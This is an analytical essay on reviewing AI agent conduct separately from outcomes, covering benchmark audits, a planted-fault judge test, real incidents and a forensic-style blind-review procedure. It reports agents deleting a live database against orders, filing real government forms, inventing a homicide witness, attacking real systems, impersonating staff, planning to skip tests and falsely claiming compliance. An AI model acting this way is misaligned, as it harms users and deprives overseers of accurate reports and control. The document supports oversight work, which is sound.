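Some low scores may also reflect a faulty record. Two lucky passes on a problem from the Python library Requests apparently contain no edit to the source code. Either the unrepaired program passed the tests, or processing removed the edit from the trace. If processing removed it, the score is weak evidence of how the agent worked.

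### How the result gets back into the score

The score for lucky passes is supposed to measure the process, but the result affects it in three ways. The maps consist only of runs that passed, and every passing run receives 10 points for passing. Using an earlier set of runs and a closely related score, the researchers also chose the cutoff that best separated passing runs from failing ones, so a lucky pass is roughly a passing run that resembles a failing one.

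All passing runs get the same 10-point bonus, so it doesn't change their order, but it does reduce how many fall below the cutoff of 47. A passing run counts as lucky only if it scores under 37 on everything else. Without the bonus, and with the same cutoff, every run that now scores between 47 and 57 would also count as lucky. Passing scores cluster between 50 and 75, so the number of lucky passes could rise considerably.

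Sahoo and colleagues never scored a run against a map that contained it, and they tested whether lucky passes in the maps distort the scores. On 30 of the 47 problems, at least one lucky pass could have gone into the map. In a separate analysis with newly built maps, leaving out lucky passes raised the rate from 8.3% to 9.2% and didn't change the ranking of the models. The distortion is small, at least for shortcuts that only some agents take.

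But if nearly every successful run skips the same check, the omission will look normal on the map and no run will lose points for it. Removing lucky passes wouldn't help, because none of those runs would count as lucky. Organisations come to accept foam strikes and damaged seals in a similar way, by using their own past successes as the standard. A policy document avoids this problem unless it only records what usually works.

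### Why the rates can't be compared

| Audit | What counts as a fault | Share with a fault | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | A required lookup is missing before a data change | 8–17% | Runs in which the agent changed data |
| Sahoo and colleagues | The run scores below 47 | 11% | Passing coding runs |
| Cao and colleagues | The run fails any of six checks | 27–78% | Successful airline and retail runs |
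| *PolicyGuide* | The run misses any item on an ordered checklist | 37–76% | Successful telecom runs |
| Sharma and colleagues | The run breaks any extracted rule | 83% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs with a perfect score |

The audits in this table define faults differently, so their rates can't establish that coding agents are more careful than customer-service agents, or that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most careless model. GPT-5's false "Gold member" summary is a fault under the six checks but not under the search for missing lookups. AgentPex counts a run as faulted whether it contains an unchecked cancellation or a friendly remark. The audits also cover different models, dating from 2024 to early 2026, so none of the rates describes the newest ones.

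Comparisons within one audit are safer. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, although both models passed well over half of their runs. The models might have differed only because they solved different problems, but their ranking by average quality score stayed the same on the 22 problems that all eight models had solved at least once.

### Testing a judge with planted faults

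Most of these audits lack a reliable count of the faults their judges missed. *trajectory-judge* avoids this problem by planting the faults. Its author, Hadi Mohammadi, wrote a script that handles refund requests correctly in a simulated support desk. He kept 100 of the script's runs unchanged and made 300 faulty ones, each by changing a single step in a correct run and replaying it. One kind of fault is issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. If the customer was entitled to a full refund anyway, the amount refunded and the agent's reply are the same as in the correct run, so the faulty run is a lucky success by design.

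A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged the runs. Given only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. Among the correct runs, it flagged 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds but none of 50 requests that the agent rightly escalated because they were too late, not refundable or from the wrong customer. A skipped eligibility check matters only where the agent issues a refund, so the judge flagged many of these faults simply because it tended to flag refunds.

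Paired discrimination removes that effect. It compares each faulty run with the correct run from which Mohammadi made it:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The judge that read only the request and reply scored +0.16. The same model scored +0.83 when it saw every step and was told to check each one.

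| Planted fault | Reply only: faults flagged | Reply only: paired score | Every step: faults flagged | Every step: paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result, same reply | 43% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Wrong result, same reply | 73% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Correct result, but an invented promise in the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| The agent stops early and sends a holding message | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |

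The top row is the most relevant to lucky successes. The judge that checked every step found all 125 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. The judge that read only the reply flagged 43% of the faulty runs, but these flags don't count as detections because the replies were identical to those in the correct originals. Raw detection rates can mislead even more. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, caught 99% of all the faults by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, and its paired score was about zero.

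The gap between +0.16 and +0.83 comes from differences in both what the judges saw and what their instructions said. In October 2026, Mohammadi varied the two separately. On the faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply scored +0.69, compared with +1.00 for one told to check each step. The judge told to assess only the reply caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. A reviewer therefore needs the trace to find faults that don't change the reply, and instructions to check each step also help.

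The judge checked the steps but missed most of the invented promises in the reply, including a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace. Of four invented sentences, it caught an apology with a voucher all 8 times and the other three once in 42 runs. An audit of false statements, like the one by Cao and colleagues, probably needs a separate instruction to compare the reply with the data.

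The +0.83 probably overstates how well the judge would do on real agents. When Mohammadi let the Qwen model handle 60 requests itself, his rule checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. A model with the step-by-step instructions flagged 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. The judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's alarms could be false.

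### When results improve the judge

Although knowing the result can lead a judge into error, a judge who never learns how runs ended may trust an agent's polished confirmation even when the booking returned an error. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used true results to correct this mistake in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*.

The RubricForge method starts with runs whose outcomes the researchers already know. A 7-billion-parameter model judges whether each run succeeded, using a written list of criteria. The software compares the verdicts with the outcomes, rewrites the criteria based on the mistakes, and keeps the version whose verdicts best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs. The model then applies these fixed criteria to new tasks without knowing the results.

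On τ-bench, the judge passed 17.3% of failed runs as successes with general-purpose criteria and 11.5% with learned criteria. This is a reduction of about a third, although the paper describes such errors as roughly half as frequent. The difference comes from just three runs, which the judge passed with the general criteria but caught with the learned ones. If the two sets of criteria were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same set about one time in four, so the improvement could be chance. The paper reports that it is not statistically significant. On WebShop, a set of simulated shopping tasks, the learned criteria ranked runs slightly better but gave less accurate scores.

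The idea is plausible, though the evidence is thin. Quinn and colleagues argue that passing a failed run is more dangerous than failing a good one, because the first mistake puts a broken agent into use and the second only requires another attempt. A judge can learn from the results of past runs which signs of success are unreliable. This isn't outcome bias, since the judge doesn't know how the run it is reviewing ended.

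But criteria learned this way predict success, and a careless run can succeed. In Mohammadi's support desk, a full-price refund without an eligibility check always ends correctly, so criteria tuned to results would not penalize the missing check. If nine in ten old backup folders have a newer copy, such criteria would also pass most unchecked deletions. A team that wants a judge of conduct has to train it on runs that people have labelled for conduct. The team can use true results to train a separate judge of whether the task succeeded.

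Results can still help show which rules matter. Across AgentPex's runs, those that failed the benchmark averaged 56.9 out of 100 for following the rules on replies and confirmations, while those that passed averaged 70.2. A team could run the same comparison for each rule and give less weight to breaches that never accompany failure. But the team might then underweight rules that guard against rare disasters, because a shortcut that causes serious harm once in a thousand runs could easily cause none in a few hundred.

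## Reports of real incidents and the reviews that followed

Most of the customers in those audits were simulated, so nobody outside the research teams had a stake in the verdict. After a real incident, the reviewer may be the person who lost the data, the company that built the agent or the police department that received a false report from the agent. These reviewers often differ in whether they judge what the agent did, the harm or the company behind the agent.

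| Incident | What the agent did | What resulted | Who reviewed it | What the review graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a code freeze | A rollback worked | The agent itself; Replit's chief executive | The agent: conduct and harm mixed together. The chief executive: the access that made the deletion possible |
| Visa forms, May and August 2026 | Filed 20 incomplete applications on a live government site | Nobody had processed them when reviewers found them | Anthropic | Conduct and harm, separately |
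| Police tip, July 2026 | Invented a witness's recollection about a homicide | The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators | Anthropic; the Philadelphia police | Anthropic: conduct and harm, separately. The police: the false statement and the company's delay |
| Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | Probed the site and impersonated staff | No access to private data | Epoch AI | The attempts, with harm reported separately |

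### A self-assessment of 95 out of 100

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit, a coding service with an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it had instructions not to change anything.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted that it had violated explicit instructions and "destroyed months of work", according to Tom's Hardware. He asked it to score how bad its conduct was, and it answered 95 out of 100. It also told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, Lemkin soon posted that the rollback had worked.

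| The agent's claim | What proved true |
|---|---|
| It violated explicit instructions | Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| It destroyed months of work | The rollback worked, so the deletion was reversible |
| Nobody could restore the database | False |
| It "panicked instead of thinking" | The agent's own messages can't establish this |

It isn't clear whether the score of 95 measured the harm or the agent's conduct. The AI Incident Database describes a scale for the severity of the agent's actions, while Tom's Hardware calls it a "data catastrophe scale". Recovering the data should have sharply lowered a score for harm but left a score for conduct unchanged, so the 95 can't be corrected without knowing which it measured.

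The agent's claim that the data couldn't be recovered was also poor conduct, and it was easy to check. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and rebuilt everything by hand, he would have redone work that a rollback could have restored. An excessively harsh self-review can therefore do harm, because people rely on it when deciding how to respond to the damage.

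The overstatement also persisted in an outside record. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Its summary is marked as AI-generated, and its classification rests partly on "permanent data loss". The entry is dated July 19, but the news site LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's post about the successful rollback with a date of July 18. Anyone who measures the severity of agent failures from such entries will count a loss that Lemkin had already reversed.

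Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases would prevent a careless deletion whether or not it could be undone, while better rollback only limits the damage. Unlike the agent's apology, Masad's review therefore led to a remedy for the conduct as well as the harm.

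### Visa forms and an invented witness

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude overstepped on real websites by submitting sensitive forms, running commands on an outside server, or accessing restricted data.

Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that AI agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department after practice environments failed to load. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agents filed one in May and the other 19 in August, and none had been processed when reviewers found them.

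The May application apparently prompted no complaint and caused no visible damage, so nothing drew attention to it before the August filings. If someone had reviewed that run in May, the company might have prevented the other 19, although the later filings may have had additional causes. This is a real case of the selection problem in harm-triggered review, where a fault can go unnoticed because it has not yet caused visible harm.

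The false tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. The website contained no description of the perpetrator. Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

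The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, so sending one was not in itself a breach. The model's error was inventing a witness's memory on a page that, as far as it could tell, belonged to a real murder investigation. Whoever designed the test also bears some responsibility for sending an agent to random live pages with permission to submit forms.

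Anthropic concluded that Claude appeared to have been producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it said further analysis might change this view. The police objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide. Both positions can be right, because an agent can be careless about who will read what it submits without wishing to deceive them.

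Submitting the visa forms looks worse when judged against the task. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". Anthropic classes most of the cases it disclosed as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That is a judgment of conduct, so it would apply equally if a consular officer had spent a week processing the forms.

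### Minimal impact, but no live internet

Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. These judgments are consistent because the first is about the harm that occurred and the second is about whether monitoring would catch the behaviour if it happened again.

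The first is about results, and the evidence supports it fairly well for the tip and the visa forms. Bonifacic (2026) makes a similar observation in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, expressing relief that the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. The second is a decision about future runs, which depends on how often agents will do such things, how much harm the next case could do and how soon anyone would notice.

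The record on that last point was poor. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and the police learned of it only because Anthropic told them in the second week of October. The tip had not reached a detective, but Anthropic's safeguards were not the reason. It had been marked as spam in the website's records, and a more plausible message, or one with a phone number, might not have been. Suspending access was a reasonable response to that uncertainty even though the known damage was small.

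Anthropic also judged the behaviours "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than incidents it had disclosed earlier. This statement follows the one about minimal impact, so a reader could easily take the low harm as the reason for the low severity. The low harm might be one reason, but persisting on a web form is also different conduct from intruding into a company's systems.

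Outsiders judged the company as well as the model. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Cross reports that a White House task force responded by demanding immediate disclosure of unauthorised agent behaviour, which it called "not optional". A harmless outcome is a poor defence against either complaint, because neither the police nor the government could have known the outcome was harmless until someone told them.

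Anthropic also built tooling that, in testing, blocked every case the company had described. This test is necessary but weak, because engineers who know the cases can design a tool to block those specific cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the company's voluntary disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underscored the need for independent verification.

### Changing what the agent believed

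The earlier incidents led to a more thorough review of conduct, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

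The models' beliefs are central to judging their conduct, because attacking a simulated company is part of the exercise, while attacking a real one is a serious wrong. Since the models had received false information, they might seem to have acted soundly but with a bad result.

Anthropic tested that defence by editing one of the transcripts to include stronger hints that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so the false briefing did not fully excuse its behaviour in that case. This kind of test changes the information available before the decision and does not involve the outcome, which makes it far more useful for judging conduct than asking the model afterwards why it acted. However, the test covered only one edited transcript, and a model may still suspect a simulation despite hints to the contrary.

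Another model did better with a similar false briefing. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal research model compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded on its own that the system was not part of the exercise. Stopping counts in the model's favour regardless of how much damage it had already done. But it had scanned about 9,000 targets by then, and a reviewer would want to know whether it had overlooked earlier signs that it was outside the exercise.

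Anthropic concluded overall that Claude's actions were "misaligned" but stayed within a narrow scope, because the models kept to the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop and never tried to hide evidence. These reasons all concern conduct, and a reviewer could check each one in the traces without learning what happened to the affected companies.

### Attempts on Epoch AI's website

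Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes three events from October 2026 in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. During an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, agents probed the institute's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they accessed no private data.

A review triggered only by a data breach would have missed all three events. Epoch AI reported the attempts as an incident and stated separately that the agents did not gain access. This separation is useful because the lack of a breach is weak evidence of restraint. The agents may have failed because the site was well defended, because they chose an unpromising approach, or because they stopped voluntarily, and only the last would reflect well on their conduct. Impersonating staff would be deceptive even if no one believed it.

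The organisation that receives such an attempt can usually see what reached its servers, while the organisation running the agent has the instructions and the trace. Each can misjudge the agent without the other's records. For example, a website owner could think an agent probed the site unprompted when it had been ordered to do so. An evaluator that reads only the agent's closing summary could miss the impersonation.

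*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sets out which information investigators need for different causes of an incident and gives two examples. In one, an agent with remote access to a user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable, so investigators would need to know what access it had and which commands it ran. In the other, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests, which the finished code alone might not have shown.

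Outside investigators often have much less information. Transluce publishes agent activity that it and volunteers find on the public internet. One entry in its *Incident Investigations* concerns a possible new agent task, searching historical newspapers, but the model and operator are unknown. Another describes agents trying to get past website restrictions during benchmark runs, but doesn't establish that any of them succeeded. Readers can learn about harmless attempts from such reports, but not what the agents had been told to do.

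Some catalogues do not score incidents by harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each of its 44 cases on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection), so a failed attempt can score as high as a successful one. Twenty-five of the cases involve some of both. However, the catalogue includes only agents that deliberately acted against a user's intentions, so it would exclude an honest mistake such as carelessly deleting a backup folder without checking it.

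### How accurate agents' accounts are

The Replit agent exaggerated the damage after its user discovered it, but agents that nobody has yet challenged tend to understate what went wrong. Nearly every failed run in the *HANDBOOK.md* benchmark ended with the agent falsely claiming that it had complied. *HANDBOOK.md* calls the agent's self-report "the least reliable artifact in the trajectory".

Its examples show that false assurances can arise in different ways. In a medical billing task, the handbook required a hold if a laboratory result was more than six months old. The result in the folder was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then claimed to have worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". It had no basis for that claim, and would have had none even if the result had been recent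 enough.

Claude Opus 4.8 made a different mistake in a finance task. Expenses above $5,000 needed a manager's approval, but the junior analyst who incurred one $7,500 expense had approved it. Claude looked up who had posted the approval and found the right information, but then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the analyst was the company's finance controller. It then told the real controller that every large item had documented approval. Because the report matched the model's conclusion, asking it to be more honest might not have helped. A reviewer would have had to compare the name with the staff records.

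If an agent claims compliance whatever it did, its claim is not evidence that it complied. The best configuration tested, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. If it claimed after every trial that it had followed the handbook, the claim would be true only 36.2% of the time, and reading it would not help a manager tell in which trials it had complied.

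That calculation is harsher than the evidence fully supports, because the researchers read failed runs and did not measure how often agents admit failure or claim success across all runs. The grading is also strict. Allowing one missed requirement raised Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest setting from 21.9% to about 46%, so it failed roughly a quarter of its trials on a single point. Most of its report on such a trial could be true. But the researchers note that the missed point was frequently an approval, a hold or a limit on the task, which a manager would most want to know about.

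Agents may therefore report success before anyone complains and confess to more than they did after a complaint. The Replit case and the benchmark involve different models and tasks, so they don't establish this pattern, but it fits the experiments in which models deferred to users. An agent's account of which files it opened is much easier to verify than its account of why it acted, such as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

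### Claude as an incident analyst

People also use AI models to investigate failures that the models did not cause. At a conference in March 2026, Alex Palcuie, an engineer on Anthropic's reliability team, spoke about using Claude this way. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) describes Claude as extremely good at reading logs and traces, but says it still struggles to tell causation from correlation.

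Claude's speed with logs is an advantage. *Anthropic Uses Claude for Its Own Incident Response*, an account of a talk, reports that when servers were returning errors on New Year's Eve, Claude Opus 4.5 identified an unhandled exception, a fault that the program had no instructions for dealing with.

Claude had more trouble identifying causes. According to daily.dev, which summarises press coverage of the talk, Claude misdiagnosed a broken cache as a shortage of capacity. The cache stores intermediate results so that servers don't have to recompute them. When it breaks, the servers do more work for each request and look overloaded, so the high load can be mistaken for the cause. A team that accepted the diagnosis might buy more servers and leave the cache broken. The same summary describes Claude's postmortems as readable but shallow, missing root causes and written without knowledge of a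 system's history.

An incident analyst starts with a failure and looks for something that came before it. In the unlucky failure with the backup folder, the most obvious earlier event is the deletion, which did contribute to the loss even though the agent's conduct was sound. Even a correct finding about causes therefore doesn't show whether the agent acted well, and a mistaken one can make a careful agent look negligent.

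Palcuie's account is one engineer's experience, not a measured error rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Another Anthropic engineer gives a more favourable example in Anthropic's *Claude on call*. About 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and Claude traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. The timing pointed to the true cause, as it often does, which is partly why it is so hard to avoid confusing timing with cause. An analyst can test such a diagnosis by switching the setting back and seeing whether the tests return, but no comparable experiment can show whether an agent's past decision was reasonable.

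### Missing denominators and missing incidents

These cases can't show how often agents behave unsoundly. The 20 visa forms would imply a much higher rate if they came from 40 runs than if they came from 4 million. Published cases are also a small selection. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026. Companies choose which of these to describe, and severe or strange ones are more likely to become public.

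A case report also cannot establish why a reviewer reached a verdict. Anthropic judged the police tip less severe than its earlier incidents, but nobody can know whether it would have reached the same conclusion if a detective had wasted a month on the tip. The reviewers' interests may also have affected their verdicts, since Anthropic was assessing its own product and the police were the ones deceived. Anthropic has published the transcript behind its simulation test, so outsiders could at least show reviewers versions of it with different endings.

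Incidents that nobody notices are the hardest to learn from. Fortune reported that none of the organisations affected by the first three security incidents had detected the intrusions before Anthropic told them. Anthropic found those three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. The office also requested the models' task prompts and reasoning, which a reviewer would need to judge the models' conduct.

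While preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts from runs with internet access that its first search had missed, and then found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

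Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the wider search was complete. A search with an independent 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four one time in 16. The four also came from exercises built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually similar, and a search that found one would probably find the rest. Anthropic discovered the false police tip less than three weeks after publishing these results. The tip doesn't contradict them, because the company considered it much less severe, but a search for serious intrusions gives little assurance about careless actions that happened to do no damage.

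## A review procedure that judges conduct before the result

In most of those incidents, reviewers knew about the damage before they judged what the agent had done. A team can reverse that order by having a reviewer judge the conduct from a record that stops just before the result, write down a verdict, and only then learn how the run ended. This procedure combines steps from the experiments on people and on models with a method from forensic science, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

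### The backup folder, reviewed twice

First, a program or a person who will not judge the run prepares a file on it. For the unchecked deletion, the file contains the engineer's request, the agent's permissions, and every command and its output before the deletion. It leaves out what the agent wrote afterwards because, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* argues, external records are better evidence than an agent's own account.

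The file also lists the checks available to the agent, but not what they would have found, because those findings would reveal the result.

A fresh reviewer, who hasn't been told that anything went wrong, then fills in the first part of a form.

| Part 1: before the result | Unchecked deletion |
|---|---|
| What was the task, and what limits applied? | Free some disk space; no rule about backups |
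| What did the agent know? | The folder was large and old. The agent assumed that a newer copy existed |
| What else could it have checked, and at what cost? | The storage service's file list, in a few seconds |
| Which necessary steps are missing? | Finding a newer copy and comparing it with the folder |
| Was there a good reason to skip them? | None in the record |
| What was at risk? | A one in ten chance of 40 hours' work |
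| Verdict (sound, unsound or can't tell) and confidence | Unsound, 95% |

The reviewer then learns the result and completes the second part. The two columns show the answers for the two endings.

| Part 2: after the result | The files survived | The files are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result expose a fact the agent could have known, or a risk the reviewer misjudged? | No. Part 1 already counts the missing check | No, for the same reason |
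| Final verdict | Unsound | Unsound |
| What else could plausibly have happened? | No newer copy, and 40 hours of rebuilding | A newer copy, and no complaint from anyone |
| What should later runs do differently? ("No change" is allowed) | Find and compare a newer copy before deleting a backup | The same |
| What needs repair? | Nothing | Someone has to rebuild the files |

Only the repair and the list of other possible results differ. Listing those results before writing the lesson is meant to stop the reviewer from writing a rule that fits only what happened.

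The result can matter more when the agent was careful. Suppose it found a newer copy and compared the two, but the storage service lost the copy that night. The first verdict is "sound". If nobody could have foreseen the fault, the verdict stands and the lesson is "no change". But if the investigation finds that the service had posted a warning about failing disks that afternoon, where the agent could easily have seen it, the reviewer may revise the verdict because of the warning. To check the revision, the reviewer can ask whether the warning would have counted against the agent even if the copy had survived, and here it would.

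The reviewer may also have misjudged the risk. If the agent could have read company records showing that three in ten old folders have no newer copy, the estimate of one in ten was wrong. A single missing copy doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because something with a one in ten chance sometimes happens.

The team should put a random sample of runs that ended well into the same queue. This catches lucky successes, and a review request no longer implies a failure. If 5% of the successful runs are unsound, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one.

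### Which steps researchers have tested

| Step | Tested on | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct what the agent knew | Untested | No direct comparison of reviews with and without this step |
| Use a new session | Models | Models rated their own patches more accurately in a new conversation |
| Withhold the result | People only | In three of four cases, doctors rated care lower after a bad ending than with no ending |
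| Check each necessary step | Models | The judge in *trajectory-judge* found every planted fault that left the reply unchanged |
| Record a verdict first | Untested | Recording a risk estimate first did not stop 2023 models from shifting it |
| Reveal the result, but limit revisions | Untested | Forensic scientists have proposed such limits |
| List other plausible results | Untested | Showing models both endings had mixed effects |
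| Write a lesson, with "no change" allowed | Models | With one instruction for successes and failures, it cut Nakayashiki's rate of worse-tool choices from 11.6% to 3.1% |
| Include runs that ended well | People only | Soldiers who reviewed successes as well as failures improved more |

Recording a verdict, revealing the result and limiting revisions are the steps that make the procedure distinctive, but they are also the least tested. Research on anchoring, the influence of an earlier number on a later estimate, suggests a possible difficulty. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how seeing a prior score affects an AI judge. The researchers tried remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

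A reviewer that sees its own first verdict may anchor on it. This could help if the reviewer would otherwise change the verdict only because of how things turned out, but it could hurt if the result exposes a real oversight. A second reviewer should not see the first verdict. The person who prepares the file should also keep their own opinion out of it, because in the database case from *Grounded but Not Immune*, one false note outweighed what the judge had confirmed for itself.

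### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners have a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may see a match in an unclear print. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, that showed the influence of confirmation bias.

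A forensic laboratory can withhold a confession from its examiners, because they don't need it to compare two fingerprints. NCJRS, a US criminal-justice library, describes a project that examined an arrangement in which a case manager knows the full case and gives examiners only the information their task requires. The person who prepares the file on an agent's run does the same for the reviewer.

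The suspect's own fingerprint is harder to deal with because the examiner needs it for the comparison, but after seeing it may find the same features in a smudge from the crime scene. The 2008 letter *Sequential Unmasking*, by Dan Krane and colleagues, proposed that examiners of DNA evidence analyse and document the crime-scene sample before seeing the suspect's.

The original method let examiners change their first analysis as often as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also has examiners state their confidence in the first analysis before they see the suspect's sample. Examiners can then revise a tentative judgment fairly easily, but the laboratory might require a blind review by a second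 examiner before they change a confident one, or forbid the change. A laboratory could also cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis without deleting anything.

The FBI moved towards a linear order partly because in 2004 it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* links the change to an official inquiry's findings about circular reasoning in that case. A later, expanded version of the method covers other expert judgments. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts using it start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Laboratories had received little concrete guidance on applying this version, so *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from the US forensic-statistics research centre CSAFE,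 presents a tool for doing so.

The case for sequential unmasking rests more on evidence that context biases examiners than on evidence that the method prevents this bias. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) ran what they believe was the first test of sequencing in criminal risk assessment. They asked 308 people, most with no experience of such work, to assess a fictitious man convicted of rape. Participants first completed a standard scale based on facts such as his age and criminal record, and learned that the correct score put his risk of reoffending below average. They then said whether their own assessment was higher, lower or the same.

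Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. Of those who never saw the details, 48% departed from the scale's score, compared with 76% of those who read them at the start and 72% of those who read them after completing the scale. Nearly all the departures were upward. Withholding the details therefore clearly reduced departures, but delaying them had little or no effect.

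This is discouraging for any procedure that only reveals the result late, but it doesn't test the form above. The participants read the delayed details before giving their own assessment, so they had no earlier verdict to defend or revise, whereas the form has the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the result. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, a reply to Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, Oberlader and Verschuere agree that other parts of the expanded method, such as documenting changes, still need testing, and that future studies should use experts. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride had also pointed out that the method would exclude irrelevant details altogether.

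Evidence from real casework supports blind second opinions. Forensic Resources' *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* summarises a field study in which the odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high when the review was blind. For example, if examiners disagreed in 5% of non-blind reviews, they would disagree in about 21% of blind ones. According to the summary, higher-status examiners also strongly influenced the outcome of discussions.

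More disagreement in blind reviews makes agreement in non-blind reviews less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that blind reviewers are right more often. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) argues that non-blind verification tends to reinforce errors and that laboratories should abandon it.

A team reviewing an agent could use the same idea for disputed revisions. If learning the result leads a reviewer to reverse a confident verdict, the team would add the new fact to the file, still without the result, and give the file to a second reviewer. In the case of the failing disks, the second reviewer would read the service's warning without learning that the copy was lost.

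### Objections to the procedure

One objection is that traces often reveal the result. Removing the ending is easy when the only decision to judge is a single deletion. In a run with forty decisions, the output of each action is part of what the agent knew when it took the next, so the reviewer has to judge the run in stages. Some forensic evidence poses the same problem. Dror and colleagues give the example of handwriting and voice samples, in which the meaning of the words can bias the examiner.

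A team can test whether the file reveals the outcome by asking reviewers, after they record the verdict, to guess how the run ended. Careless runs end badly more often, so reviewers should guess slightly better than chance even if the file reveals nothing. If they are almost always right, the file probably contains a clue.

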